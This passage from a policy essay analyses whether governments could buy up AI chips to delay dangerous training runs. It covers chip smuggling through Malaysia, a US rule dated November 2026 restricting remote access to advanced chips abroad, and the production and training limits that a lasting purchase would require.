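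That reply works better for a country trying to stay ahead, which can tolerate some smuggling, than for a coalition trying to prevent every dangerous training run, which can tolerate very little. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, the difference would buy roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. That is well under 1% of the world's stock, but in theory enough to repeat GPT-4's training within days.

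Even supporters of a halt consider much of this unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI document, lists among its open questions how governments could use chip controls to sustain a long moratorium and how long a country would need to make AI chips by itself.

### The American rule on foreign data centres

Chip rental has already weakened export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips but apparently could legally rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

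On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". MIRI's draft treaty uses the same kind of score. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as about 750 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its parent company has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

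The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, its operator needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers, can be exempt from the limit on remote access.

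BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them.

The rule is useful for a chip buyback mainly as a model. The monthly reports must identify the product, its quantity and computing power, the final user and that user's parent company, which is most of what an international register would need. But the threshold is high for enforcing a halt. MIRI calculates that 750 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in its draft treaty, in about 16 days.

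The exception for American companies leaves a larger gap. If the American government bought chips from a cloud company in Virginia, the company could install new ones in Malaysia and rent them to the same customers. To stop that, the United States would have to limit what its own companies install and rent abroad. It already claims authority over many chips made in other countries with American technology, and BIS kept that claim in the new rule.

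### The production limits a lasting purchase needs

Suppose governments buy 30% of the mid-2026 stock, leaving about 22 million H100-equivalents, and want to hold the total there. If chips stay in service for six years, makers could sell only about 3.6 million a year, to replace scrapped chips. They sold about 19 million in the year to mid-2026, so sales would have to fall by roughly four-fifths. If owners kept their chips running until they broke, sales would have to be lower still.

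A looser limit would produce a shorter delay. If governments bought half of the chips and cut growth from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the chip stock would take about 32 months to recover instead of nine. But with algorithms improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the world could train the same models as before after about six months. Ending chip production would extend that to only eight months. For the purchase to have a lasting effect, governments would therefore also need to limit training and tighten that limit as algorithms improve. MIRI's agreement lets officials lower its compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the member governments' council objects.

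Without a limit on production, a government's standing offer to buy chips would mostly pay for larger factories. The limit would have to bind makers in every country that can produce advanced chips, and participating countries would have to keep chipmaking equipment from reaching new makers. A government could impose the limit by law, or by acting as the only buyer of new AI chips under contracts that fix how many the makers produce.

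A purchase without these limits could still cause a short delay. On the earlier estimates, buying half of the world's chips would cost about $853 billion and set the stock back by at most nine months, or nearly $100 billion per month of delay. Allowing for better algorithms roughly doubles that monthly cost. A few months might be very valuable after a serious accident if legislators used them to pass limits on production and training. For a pause that short, the government should probably rent the chips instead. At $2.90 an hour, renting an H100 for four months costs about $8,500, less than a third of its resale price, although renting so many chips would also drive up the price.
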